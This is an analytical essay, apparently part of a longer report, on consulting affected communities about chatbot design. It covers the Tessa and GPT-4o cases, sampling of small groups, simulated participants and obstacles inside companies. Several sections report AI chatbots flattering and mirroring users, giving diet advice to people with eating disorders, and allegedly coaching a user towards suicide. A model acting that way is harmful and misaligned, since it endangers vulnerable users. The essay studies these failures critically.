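| Tessa | About seven months after Ostroff's report, but under a day after Maxwell's | Diet advice to people looking for help with an eating disorder | NEDA withdrew the chatbot, and NEDA and Cass apologised |
| Lee Luda | Under three weeks after launch | Insults to minorities and exposure of private messages | Scatter Lab withdrew Luda and relaunched a rebuilt version in 2022 |
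| ChatGPT for Teens | The test results came 50 days after launch, and OpenAI replied at once | Missed referrals and alerts in simulated crises | OpenAI disputed the findings and defended some features as intended |

The table includes only harm that somebody noticed. Maxwell and the Common Sense Media testers were looking for faults, so their conversations don't show how many people in real trouble had similar ones.

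Tessa is the strongest case for earlier consultation. Maxwell found the fault in one conversation that began with an ordinary question, so a few people with her experience would very probably have found it if they had tested the upgraded version. Cass needed to consult them when it changed how Tessa produced replies, even if it had already done so in 2018. They might have objected then to Tessa's praise for someone who planned not to eat, but they could not have tested a feature that Cass added four years later.

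For ChatGPT for Teens, the effects of hearing affected people only after release varied by safeguard. A trial with a dozen volunteer families could have shown OpenAI in a week that alerts weren't arriving, without drawing on anyone's lived experience. Parents could have contributed earlier by saying how quickly they needed an alert for it to be useful. People who have been suicidal could have helped with the missed referrals, since they know how someone hints at a plan without stating it.

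Consultation might not have removed the friendly tone, because many teenagers probably like it. It may even have caused one of the alleged faults. OpenAI says it made Study Hours flexible after talking to education experts and teenagers, and Common Sense Media considers that flexibility a failure of parental control.

Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. NEDA and OpenAI surely received other warnings, about problems that never happened, and those went unreported. But OpenAI can't claim it didn't know about the problems with the alerts, which an outside group had found slow and unreliable nine months before the launch. OpenAI could have let the same group repeat its test on the new mode in early August and announced the results with the product. If the alerts had failed, the company could have launched the homework features on time and told parents not to rely on the alerts yet.

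## Who can speak for an affected community, and what if affected groups disagree?

Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers, so they could find out whether an alert reached a parent but not whether real teenagers would stop confiding in ChatGPT if they knew about the alerts. To learn that, a developer has to ask teenagers or somebody who can speak for them.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between standing for people by resembling them and acting for them by looking after their interests. A random sample stands for the public, while a psychiatrist acts for patients she may not resemble. Members of parliament have a further claim because voters choose them and can remove them. Affected groups seldom choose the people chatbot developers consult and cannot dismiss them, so it matters a good deal what each kind of spokesperson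 knows and tends to get wrong.

### Random samples and small groups

Everyone has the same chance of entering a random sample, so neither the developer nor a campaigner can pick participants for their opinions. The people chosen therefore have a good claim to speak for the public as a whole, but they may include hardly anyone from a small group.

If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n people will include n × p of its members on average, and the chance that it includes none is (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 1,000 will include, on average, five members of a group that is 0.5 per cent of the population. For a group that is 0.1 per cent, the average is one, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample includes none.

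Five people are too few to measure a group's opinion. To find 200 members of a group that is 0.1 per cent of the population, the developer would have to survey about 200,000 people.

The usual remedy is over-recruitment, which means recruiting more members of a group than its share of the population would justify. This gives a much better picture of the group's views, but the developer has to decide how much their answers should count in the total. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the population has a particular eating disorder, and a developer asks 250 people who have it and 1,000 people who don't about daily calorie targets. All 250 oppose the targets, and 600 of the 1,000 favour them. In the raw total, 600 of 1,250 people are in favour, or 48 per cent, which is short of a majority. If the developer weights the answers to match the population, each person with the disorder counts about one-fiftieth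 as much as each of the others, and support rises to a majority of 59.7 per cent.

The weighted figure is a fair estimate of what the population thinks, but it gives the 250 people with the disorder almost no influence. The raw figure depends on how many people with the disorder the developer could afford to find. If it had found only 150, the feature would have won by 52 per cent to 48. Counting the two groups separately is safer, as with value dams. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the people with the disorder more weight because they have more at stake, but that is an ethical judgement that cannot be derived from any sampling method.

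Finding the 250 people is also difficult. Clinics and charities mostly know people who have sought treatment or chosen to get involved with a charity. An open survey that pays participants attracts people who wrongly say they have the condition. If 0.1 per cent of people have it and 1 per cent of everyone else ticks the box by mistake or for the money, a survey of 100,000 people will find 100 people with the condition and about 1,000 without it. Follow-up questions that only someone with the condition could easily answer would remove many of the false cases.

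### People who know the community

People with lived experience have the most direct claim to speak, because they bear the consequences and notice what others miss. Sharon Maxwell saw what was wrong with Tessa's advice in one conversation. But one person's experience can differ from that of most people with the same condition, and volunteers are often those who are well and confident enough to take part and are free during the day. If a developer keeps inviting the same few people, they may also come to know its staff better than they know other patients.

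An advocacy organisation hears from far more people than any panel. It can pay somebody to read technical documents, and it will still exist when the developer changes the chatbot next year. But it also has its own donors, rivals and projects. NEDA knew a great deal about eating disorders, yet it was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa, so it had reasons to hope Tessa worked. Organisations that claim to represent the same people can also disagree. Groups run by parents of autistic children and groups run by autistic adults have argued for decades about whether to look for a cure. Before relying on an organisation, a developer should find out who funds it, whether members of the community run it, and when it last asked them about the question at hand.

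Clinicians have often seen hundreds of cases, including people too ill to attend a meeting, so they can tell a common danger from a rare one. But they meet mainly people who seek treatment, and they may focus on the outcomes they are trained to treat. A clinician might judge an automatic call to the police by whether the patient survived the night, while the patient also cares about what the police did.

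Experts can still be right when most users are wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt slightly off" in the flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI launched it anyway because users who had tried it responded well. Most people like some praise, and a few users for whom constant agreement was dangerous would barely have changed the average response.

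When clinicians and patients disagree about a fact, such as whether calorie targets cause relapses, a good study should outweigh anyone's impression. It is mostly up to people who have recovered to say whether a recovered adult would rather accept a small risk than have a chatbot refuse to discuss food.

Employees who belong to an affected group know both the condition and the product. They can look at an unreleased model at any time, without a contract or a recruitment company. However, an engineer with bipolar disorder at an AI company probably has a better income and better health care than most people with the same diagnosis. She may also have to disclose her illness to make her point, and the company she is criticising pays her salary. If she warns of a problem, the company has good reason to investigate it, but it can't treat her silence as evidence that other people with the condition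 approve of the launch.

### Disagreement inside a community

People with the same condition can want opposite things from a chatbot. Someone with severe anorexia may want dieting tips, while someone who has recovered may want it to refuse to give any. The same person's view can change as they recover. Some suicidal people want to see a helpline number immediately, and others stop talking when one appears.

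A vote within the group can therefore override a minority, just as a vote of the general public can override the group. If 70 per cent want the chatbot to give the helpline number at once, the other 30 per cent may be the people least willing to ring it. A developer could offer a choice of settings, or have the chatbot ask a question before giving the number. If one rule has to serve everyone, the developer should consider what each side stands to lose as well as how many people are on each side.

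Disagreement also lets a developer choose which groups to consult. A developer that can consult either of two charities may pick the one that likes the product and then announce that it has the community's support. Publishing the other charity's objections would make this harder.

### People who cannot easily take part

Children are among the heaviest users of some chatbots. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* cites a Common Sense Media finding that 72 per cent of American teenagers have tried AI companions and 52 per cent use them regularly. Researchers normally need a parent's permission to interview a child, but parents' interests can differ from their children's. A gay teenager who hasn't told his family may fear the parental alerts his mother wants. Researchers could interview teenagers without their parents in the room, but they would still miss those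 whose parents refuse permission, and those teenagers may have the most to hide from their parents.

People should not have to advise a company while they are in a crisis. Some can say while they are well how they would like a chatbot to respond to them if they relapse. Psychiatric patients in some countries already write advance statements of this kind about their treatment. A person who has never had a crisis can't do this well, so the developer also needs to hear from people who remember one.

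Surveys of a chatbot's users miss those who have died. Suppose a chatbot talks ten people out of suicide, and ten others die by suicide after it encourages them. A survey of its users would find ten grateful people and no complaints. Bereaved families can partly correct this error, because they may have the conversations and years of knowledge of the person. But they can be mistaken about the cause, because a suicide usually has several and a chat log shows only some of them. They also cannot be sure what the person would have wanted the company to do.

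### Simulated participants

Members of small groups are hard to find, so a developer might ask a language model to answer as if it were one of them. This would take minutes, cost very little and upset nobody. Researchers test this approach by telling a model to answer survey questions as, for example, a Hispanic woman in her sixties, and comparing its answers with those of real people.

*SimBench* (2025) found that models simulated particular demographic groups less accurately than general populations. The drop was relatively small for groups defined by sex or age. The test used questions on which real groups differed most, so it probably shows the problem at its worst, but developers would also most need to consult the groups on those questions.

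A more recent study, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), found that the identity hardly changes models' answers. It compared the answers with opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. For example, if the answers were wrong by 20 percentage points, changing the identity would move them by less than 0.4 points. Identities based on race had the weakest effect.

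*Mind the Gaps* (2026) summarises two further faults that Wang and colleagues identified. The first is misportrayal, in which the model gives an outsider's idea of a group instead of what its members say about themselves, and it is worst for marginalised groups. The second is flattening, in which the model makes members of a group too similar to one another. Hu and colleagues reweighted simulated people so that their mix of personalities matched real data. This brought them about 32 per cent closer to the data than the best earlier set, but did not fix either fault.

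*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found that models combine characteristics with a "budget" of only one or two dimensions, which suggests that combining several does not help much. A simulated person described by the developer as 17, deaf, Muslim and anorexic may differ from other simulated people in far fewer ways than the description implies.

Flattening is a particular problem when the aim is to find faults. Consultation is valuable partly because one person in 20 may notice a danger that the others miss, and a model that gives 20 versions of the typical answer tends to leave that person out. If the developer simulates critics with the same model that runs its chatbot, the simulated critics may also share the chatbot's blind spots.

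Better models may reduce these errors, but the developer would still need answers from real people to check whether they had. Simulation is hardest to check for groups that are difficult to recruit. Pollsters have plenty of data about older women, for example, but very little about people who have relapsed after talking to a chatbot.

Simulated participants are still useful for preparation. A developer could test a questionnaire on them to find confusing wording before giving it to 50 real participants.

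### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI partly restored GPT-4o within 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that all subscribers could soon select it without changing their settings. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed it again. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him as calling it "a mistake" to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

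Companies that had built products on GPT-4o had several times as long to prepare for its retirement as people who regarded it as a close friend. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days. Business and education customers could keep it inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The last text versions will leave the API on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI gave software developers three months' notice of that date.

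### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said losing it without warning was a "huge blow" to a creative business.

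Lai also found that 52 per cent of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15 per cent of other posts. Only 31 posts used such words, so the exact figure means little, but the difference fits the idea that people resented both losing the model and how OpenAI removed it.

Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. In 46 per cent of the posts that contained a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42 per cent they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in about 1 per cent they wanted compensation or another remedy for their loss. A post could contain several demands. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, classified the posts. Wu has not finished checking the classifications, and the checks so far cover users' reasons but not their demands.

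Both samples consist of people who chose to post, often repeatedly. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Hundreds of thousands of people may still have been using GPT-4o each day when it was withdrawn. If there were 300,000 daily users, Wu's accounts would equal about 2 per cent of them, and nobody knows whether the rest felt as strongly.

Some observers doubt that the campaigners' wishes should count for much. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, suggests interpreting the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of the newer models' abilities. Even if this is right, grief is a harm, and the users in Lai's study who had lost a working tool had a different complaint.

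A critic in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* goes further, arguing that the campaign was itself evidence of danger because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This could be true of some users, but as a general rule it would mean that nobody who liked a chatbot could ever testify in its favour. Clinicians could have tested the theory by following several hundred remaining users and a similar group who had switched to a newer model, then comparing their health after six months.

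### Families who wanted GPT-4o gone

By early 2026, 13 lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a *Wall Street Journal* report published by To Vima, says that the Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of delusions connected with chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. The group's founder, Etienne Brisson, called GPT-4o's retirement overdue and said that many people were "still in their delusion".

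The Tech Justice Law Project, an American organisation that had brought more than half of the lawsuits, called the withdrawal an important victory for the families. Its director, Meetali Jain, condemned OpenAI in *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) for bringing the model back in August and profiting by offering it only to subscribers. More families have come forward since. A Canadian mother sued in June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

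Both sides had some basis for their view of GPT-4o. The *Journal* traces both the comfort and the danger to the model's humanlike way of building emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging users. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he cried when he learned that OpenAI was withdrawing it. One of the lawsuits alleges that the model coached a user towards suicide.

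The two groups shared one demand. The families wanted OpenAI to answer for what its model had done, and the most common demand in Wu's posts was that it answer for how it treated its users. The company could have given both groups a full explanation regardless of what it decided about GPT-4o.

### What OpenAI said it weighed

When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that it had improved the personality of its newer models, that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating, but did not mention the families or give harm as a reason.

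The low usage figure that OpenAI cited as a reason to remove GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had restricted access to the model. Only subscribers could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o.

People briefed on the decision gave the *Journal* another reason, saying officials had told internal meetings that they were struggling to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models. Altman had already said in October 2025 that the model was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", though he promised to keep it for paying adults for the time being. Lawyers for the families think the lawsuits forced the company to act. Jain points out that the announcement came a day before a judge allowed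 the 13 cases to proceed together, although OpenAI could have had several reasons for choosing that week.

If harm was an important reason, OpenAI should have said so. The remaining users could then have considered the danger to themselves, and the families would have had an acknowledgement of the harm. OpenAI would also have had to explain why GPT-4o was safe enough to leave for another 11 months in the API, where other companies could build chatbots on it. OpenAI says it consulted its well-being council about supporting users who were attached to its models, which is a different question from whether to withdraw a model.

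### Weighing opposite demands

The families seem to have a much stronger case if harms are judged by severity, because a death is worse than the loss of a companion. But by Estrella's account, a life was at stake on the other side too. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who had an AI companion on GPT-4o, warned that removing the model could lead to suicides.

Counting supporters does not settle the disagreement either. More than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep GPT-4o, while there were about 300 recorded cases of delusion and 13 lawsuits, but signing a petition takes only a minute, and petitions leave out people who have died. The 300 cases also don't show how dangerous GPT-4o was compared with other models. It was the default for so long that it would appear in most cases from that period even if it had been no worse than the alternatives. To compare models, researchers would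 need the number of serious incidents per million hours of use for each one.

The important figures are how many deaths withdrawal would prevent and how many it would cause. Suppose 300,000 people still used GPT-4o, and it led to one more suicide a year per 100,000 users than its successor. Withdrawing it would prevent three deaths a year. If losing it led one user in 50,000 to suicide, withdrawal would also cause six deaths, but only once, so it would save lives on balance after two years. Nobody has published either rate. OpenAI could have reduced the harm of withdrawal by giving users longer notice and a person to talk to, but it reportedly found the harm of continued use hard to contain.

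Users had alternatives, though many thought they were poor. OpenAI offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm in its newer models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people tried to build their own version of GPT-4o. In 28 per cent of the posts in Wu's study that gave a reason for keeping the model, users said nothing else was equivalent.

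OpenAI could also have chosen something between keeping GPT-4o and removing it in 15 days. In August 2025 it could have closed the model to new users and set a fixed removal date six months later for existing ones, with help for anyone who found the change hard. This would have stopped new attachments from forming, which matters if *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) is right that the best time to regulate such a model is before attachment spreads. It would not have satisfied the families, because people already in danger would have had another six months with the model. OpenAI could have shortened that period for users whose conversations showed signs of delusion, but it would have had to examine very private chats to find them.

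When the evidence is unclear, the better choice is to withdraw the model, because the company can restore it later, as OpenAI did in August 2025, whereas a death is irreversible. This is a good argument for withdrawing a model temporarily while researchers investigate, but a weaker one for withdrawing it permanently without an investigation.

The campaign has since moved towards demanding a release that OpenAI could never reverse. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, describes a proposal of 7 October 2026 by a supporter called BlueBeba. He wants OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, without its training data or internal tools. His supporters could then keep their companions at no running cost to OpenAI. But anybody else could run the model too, with no age check, no crisis messages and no company able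 to switch it off. A safer compromise would be for OpenAI to preserve the weights itself and let independent researchers study them, so that it could still return GPT-4o to some users if the evidence favoured it.

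## Why do AI developers find this hard to do?

The users who wanted GPT-4o back and the families who wanted it gone organised themselves, so OpenAI could easily find out what they thought. Most affected groups never approach a developer, so somebody inside the company has to find them. Researchers have interviewed some of the staff who might do this and found that many wanted to involve the public but seldom managed to.

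### Interviews inside AI companies

Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They had sent 47 personal invitations and posted on two message boards for people interested in responsible technology. Twelve invitees declined, and a couple mentioned burnout. Many of those who agreed were already interested in public participation, but when the researchers asked which methods they had used, the interviewees mostly listed methods they had only heard of. If even interested people had little to report, participation was probably rare in these companies, although some interviewees may have kept quiet about confidential work.

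One obstacle was time, because a company has to get to know a community before it needs anything from its members. Many staff also had no training in social research, and no one was clearly responsible for the work. People took it up when a particular problem arose, often without knowing what other teams had tried, and their companies did not reward them for it. Some had to present it to colleagues as a way to increase revenue.

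Paying participants is a small part of the cost. Gadiraju and colleagues paid 56 participants $450 each, or about $25,000 in total, which is trivial for a company that trains large models. Delay can cost far more. If a new product would bring in $1 million a day, waiting two weeks for a panel's report would put off $14 million in sales. A developer could avoid most of that delay by starting the consultation earlier, but this is unlikely to happen unless someone is responsible for it.

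The method interviewees mentioned most often was consulting outsiders, generally subject experts, about a product's design or usability. Interviewees saw little reason for companies to publish what they had learned, because rivals might copy their methods and publicity might backfire. One said that five years of bad headlines about technology companies had not affected share prices or revenue.

Many interviewees worried about exploiting people, particularly those whom technology companies had ignored in the past. One at a large company described colleagues who treated a conversation with "some Black people" as proof that they were being fair. The same person recalled a project on which the company told them to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

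A company can have an innocent reason to repeat a consultation, such as having recruited the wrong people. But repeating it until the answer is convenient makes the result almost worthless. If each panel from a community has a 30 per cent chance of approving a feature, a company that convenes up to five panels and stops at the first approval has an 83 per cent chance of getting one. It could truthfully announce that a panel had approved the feature. Publishing the number of panels in advance would make this trick much harder.

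Twelve interviews cannot show how common these problems were. The Ada Lovelace Institute based no policy recommendations on them and called for more trials of participation.

### Evidence since ChatGPT

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed 10 of them. Of those surveyed, 28 per cent said that their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public. Similarly, 32 per cent said that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 per cent had involved such people. OpenAI launched ChatGPT partway through the interviews, so they describe companies that had barely begun to offer chatbots to the public.

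The survey found no significant sign that developers were more likely to involve groups their system affected. This is weak evidence that they ignored the effects, because only about five respondents had involved the public at all, and with so few the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

Most of the ten people interviewed said they had contact with outsiders only late in the process, once there was something to show them. None had worked out a system's purpose together with the people it would affect. One described pressure from management to "try and get the answers that we want", which is very close to what Groves and colleagues had heard. Findings could also embarrass managers or colleagues by contradicting what they already believed. Most of the survey's respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research, and they worked in many industries, so the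 results reflect ordinary companies more than the makers of the leading chatbots.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. They found some improvement. More companies now employ people specifically to work on fairness, transparency and similar concerns, and since 2023 more teams have asked users to help test their systems. But this testing usually happens after a team has settled the main features, and often through staff who research how customers use the product. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and start-ups found it hardest to make time for it. Most of the studies concerned older systems that make predictions, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google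 DeepMind.

The largest developers have shown they can recruit people when they want to. Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted about 1,000 people on chatbot behaviour, and Meta consulted more. Lack of money is therefore a poor excuse for these companies, but the way they build and release models creates other difficulties.

### Secrecy before launch

People can influence a launch only if they learn about the product before competitors do. Deng and colleagues report that managers are often reluctant to show outsiders experimental features without clear procedures for handling the risks, and that staff are unsure whose approval they need. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that a community partner may also criticise the company publicly or draw a regulator's attention to it.

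The most practical remedy is to show the product to a small group under a confidentiality agreement. Some leading developers already do this with outside organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. But the company chooses the testers and sets the terms. A member of an affected community who signs such an agreement cannot ask others whether they share her objection, and if the company launches anyway, she cannot warn them.

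A confidentiality agreement that expired on launch day, and let her report a serious danger to a regulator before then, would solve much of this. The company might object that publishing a fault helps people exploit it. That is a good reason to withhold a way to extract instructions for a weapon, but a poor one for hiding that a chatbot recommends fasting.

Developers can do much of the consultation without revealing secrets. For example, a developer can ask people who have had eating disorders what would worry them about a chatbot that remembers every conversation, without saying that it is building one.

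### Updates that outrun consultation

A developer can change a chatbot faster than a community panel can review it. If recruiting a panel, hearing its members and writing up their advice takes three months, and the developer changes the chatbot every two weeks, the panel's advice will be about six versions out of date when it reports. Deng and colleagues found that staff struggle even to keep a model's documentation up to date at this pace.

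A developer that already reruns saved tests on every version could also agree on conditions for calling the panel back, such as a new feature or a fall in test scores, so that nobody has to meet about trivial changes. But somebody at the company has to judge whether a change meets the condition. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users kept the model's name, as did the upgrade that let Tessa give unscripted diet advice, so a rule that covered only new models would have missed both. A fall in test scores is a better trigger, at least for known faults.

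It would help if the panel examined one in five updates, chosen at random. A fault that lasted through ten updates would then have an 89 per cent chance of being in at least one version the panel saw, though the panel would still have to notice it. The panel would usually miss a fault that lasted two weeks.

### Comments that do not fit the training process

People explain what they want in stories, but developers often train a model on choices between two replies. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who bring participants into machine-learning projects and turn what they say into something engineers can use. The interviewees described a constant tension between untidy human accounts and the rigid formats that the software requires. Only two of them worked in industry, so the difficulty is not limited to companies.

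When people give feedback only by choosing between two replies, the developer doesn't learn their reasons. For example, a woman who has recovered from anorexia might say that a target of 1,500 calories a day would have been fine from a doctor who had weighed her, but dangerous from a chatbot at midnight. Her choice could show only that she preferred the reply without a number. If the developer trains the chatbot on many such choices, it may learn to withhold calorie figures from everybody, including someone with diabetes who needs them.

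Community participants' choices may be outweighed by everyone else's. If 20 participants each compare 50 pairs of replies, they produce 1,000 comparisons, or 1 per cent of a training set of 100,000. Giving their comparisons more weight would increase their influence but also magnify any mistakes in how the developer recorded their views.

The best remedy is to turn comments into written rules and example conversations, then show participants how the trained model answers questions they have not seen before, so they can object if it has learned the wrong thing from their comments. Neither STELA nor Anthropic's exercise with public rules included that last step. It would add another round of meetings after each training run, which would make the problem of speed worse.

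### One model with countless uses

Someone who helps design a chatbot for a clinic can picture a patient using it, but the underlying model may also write software, teach children and draft divorce letters. Several people interviewed by Groves and colleagues found public participation harder for systems with so many uses. One interviewee had gathered members of the public to discuss the possible benefits and harms of AI models, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no useful result.

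Suresh and colleagues argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far communities can shape a model meant for almost every purpose. They reviewed existing ways of getting outside input, including paying people to rate replies, having the public write rules, and red teaming. Most of these consulted people or included them in discussion, but left the important decisions with the developer.

They argue that companies have little incentive to share control, and that a model meant for everyone needs general rules, while affected people know most about particular situations. The rules Anthropic collected from the public included being respectful and conveying clear intentions. A teacher might struggle to say which of these a model should put first, but she could say a great deal about how an AI tutor would affect her own class.

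They propose moving much of the participation away from the general model, which they call the "foundation". They would add a "subfloor" on top of it, made up of data, tests, rules and institutions that everyone working in one field can share. A charity, union or local government might run it. Above that is the "surface", a particular product in a particular place.

One example in the proposal is software that transcribes medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. It has to understand patients with many accents and dialects. A single clinic would have too few recordings to check this, and hundreds of clinics checking separately would duplicate one another's work. Under the proposal, patients' organisations would pool recordings from their communities and identify the dangers that worry them most. An organisation in a mainly Black community might choose maternal health and ask Black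 midwives what to check. The organisations would then use the recordings to adapt a shared speech model and test it.

Each hospital relies on these tests but makes its own decision about the software. Its patients and staff consider whether they want it at all and, if so, how a patient can refuse to have it in the room. This gives them the power to turn a product down, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's participants lacked.

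People can also use the shared layer to put pressure on the developers of the foundation. In another example, writers and publishers combine their copyright claims through a union and negotiate a licence together, since a single journalist has little hope of making a developer pay for the articles it trained on. Suresh and colleagues consulted an expert on each example, but all of them are hypothetical. *Participatory AI* (2025) mentions a real project in which researchers and journalists designed a language model under journalists' control and found tensions between general-purpose models and the way journalists work.

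Sharing consultations could save a lot of effort. If ten developers each consult the same five eating-disorder charities, they need 50 sets of meetings. If the charities set up a joint body, it needs 15, five with its members and ten with the developers. But one bad rule from the joint body could spread to all ten chatbots.

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that adding layers makes it less clear who is responsible for harm. They compare the developer to the owner of an app store, who sets conditions for products that other people make. A powerful company could also take over a shared body, and running one takes time from people who may have little to spare.

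Another weakness of the proposal is that an organisation's control over how a chatbot is offered does little to protect users if the supplier can change the underlying system. A specialist charity offered Tessa for a single purpose, roughly as the proposal recommends, but this did not protect users from the supplier's upgrade. A hospital or charity would need a contract that required the supplier to give notice of such changes and let the organisation keep the old version until it had tested the new one.

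The proposal also fits ChatGPT less well than it fits a hospital. Someone who asks ChatGPT about fasting is not using a product that any community has approved. A joint body could write tests for conversations about food and send them to every developer. Suresh and colleagues want developers to respond to such demands, but the proposal does not oblige them to, so developers would still decide whether to release the general model.

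### Depth against scale

Small projects can build lasting relationships with a community, but a chatbot company deals with thousands of communities at once. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) identifies three differences between how companies and participatory projects work. Companies develop a system centrally, while participatory projects spread the work across many places. Companies also tend to sort people into categories they can count instead of letting them define their own groups, as participatory projects do. Finally, companies value public input because it improves the product, but the participatory tradition also values taking part for its own sake.

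The second difference can change who gets heard. A company might count women aged 18 to 24, because it has their ages and sexes on file. Women who talk to a chatbot to avoid eating with their families would not appear as a category until some of them described themselves that way.

Young and colleagues think these conflicts can be overcome if someone pays for the necessary infrastructure, as companies did to make their models work at scale. For participation, this would presumably mean permanent staff, local organisations, interpreters and places to meet. The comparison is reasonable, but companies expected their data centres to make money. A network of community organisations that might delay a launch is a much less attractive investment, so the money might have to come from elsewhere.

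In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) says that if a developer had to choose whom to consult, she would want it to begin with the people most likely to be harmed. Large forums such as Meta's reach many people, but they often produce abstract advice and may dilute the concerns of those with most at stake.

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 hours of people's time. It could spend one hour with each of 1,000 randomly chosen people, of whom perhaps five would have a particular eating disorder, or 40 hours with each of 25 people who have the disorder. The 25 would know the chatbot well and could describe how its replies affect them over several weeks, but they would be too few to show how common a problem is.

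Young argues that protecting the people closest to the danger will also protect everyone else. This is often true, as when a chatbot learns to recognise hints that a user is suicidal, but a rule that suits people with anorexia may be a nuisance or even a danger to people with diabetes. A developer could therefore work closely with a small group to find the faults and draft remedies, then ask a large sample whether the remedies would harm anybody else, though doing both takes longer than doing either alone.

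Companies may prefer large exercises because the results are easier to use. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared certain assumptions, including that participation must work on a large scale, concern a single model and produce agreed abstract principles. These assumptions suit a company that wants one set of instructions for its main model much better than they suit a community with an unusual problem. Moats and Ganguly suggest other forms of participation, though technology companies might not run them.

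### When participation serves only the developer

Even without the practical obstacles, a company might not listen. The sociologist Mona Sloane and her colleagues, who warned of participation-washing in machine learning, distinguished three things that people call participation. As Suresh and colleagues summarise them, the first is work, such as when a company trains a model on people's data without asking or paying them. The second is consultation, such as a single focus group about what users prefer. The third, "participation as justice", means lasting relationships that benefit both sides, in which communities help decide whether and how to build a system.

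By this standard, people who correct a chatbot's replies are doing work, even if the button they press is labelled "feedback". Paid work is fine, but it becomes participation-washing when the company describes it as a share in decisions, because outsiders may then think the community has approved the product.

*Power to the People?* (2022), by Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google and DeepMind, distinguishes between the purposes of participation. Groves and colleagues summarize these as improving an algorithm's performance, improving the process of building it, and exploring a question together. Better performance can benefit the developer alone. For example, speakers of a minority language might help a company's model understand them, and the company or its customers might then use the model to monitor what they write. Birhane and colleagues quote a French poster from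 May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" through I, you, he and we, and ends with "they profit". They accept that participation may help to build products that harm the people who took part.

A developer can benefit from a consultation without cheating anyone, since a safer chatbot is good for both the business and its users. The consultation is more suspicious if participants can help improve the product but cannot delay its release, limit it, or find out why the company rejected their advice. In that case, the developer risks very little by inviting them.

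### Pay, timing and reporting back

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* offers companies practical ways to avoid much of this. Several large technology companies founded Partnership on AI, a non-profit, in 2016, so it has close ties to the industry. The guidance warns that public participation is not good in itself and that people may feel unable to criticise the company that invited them.

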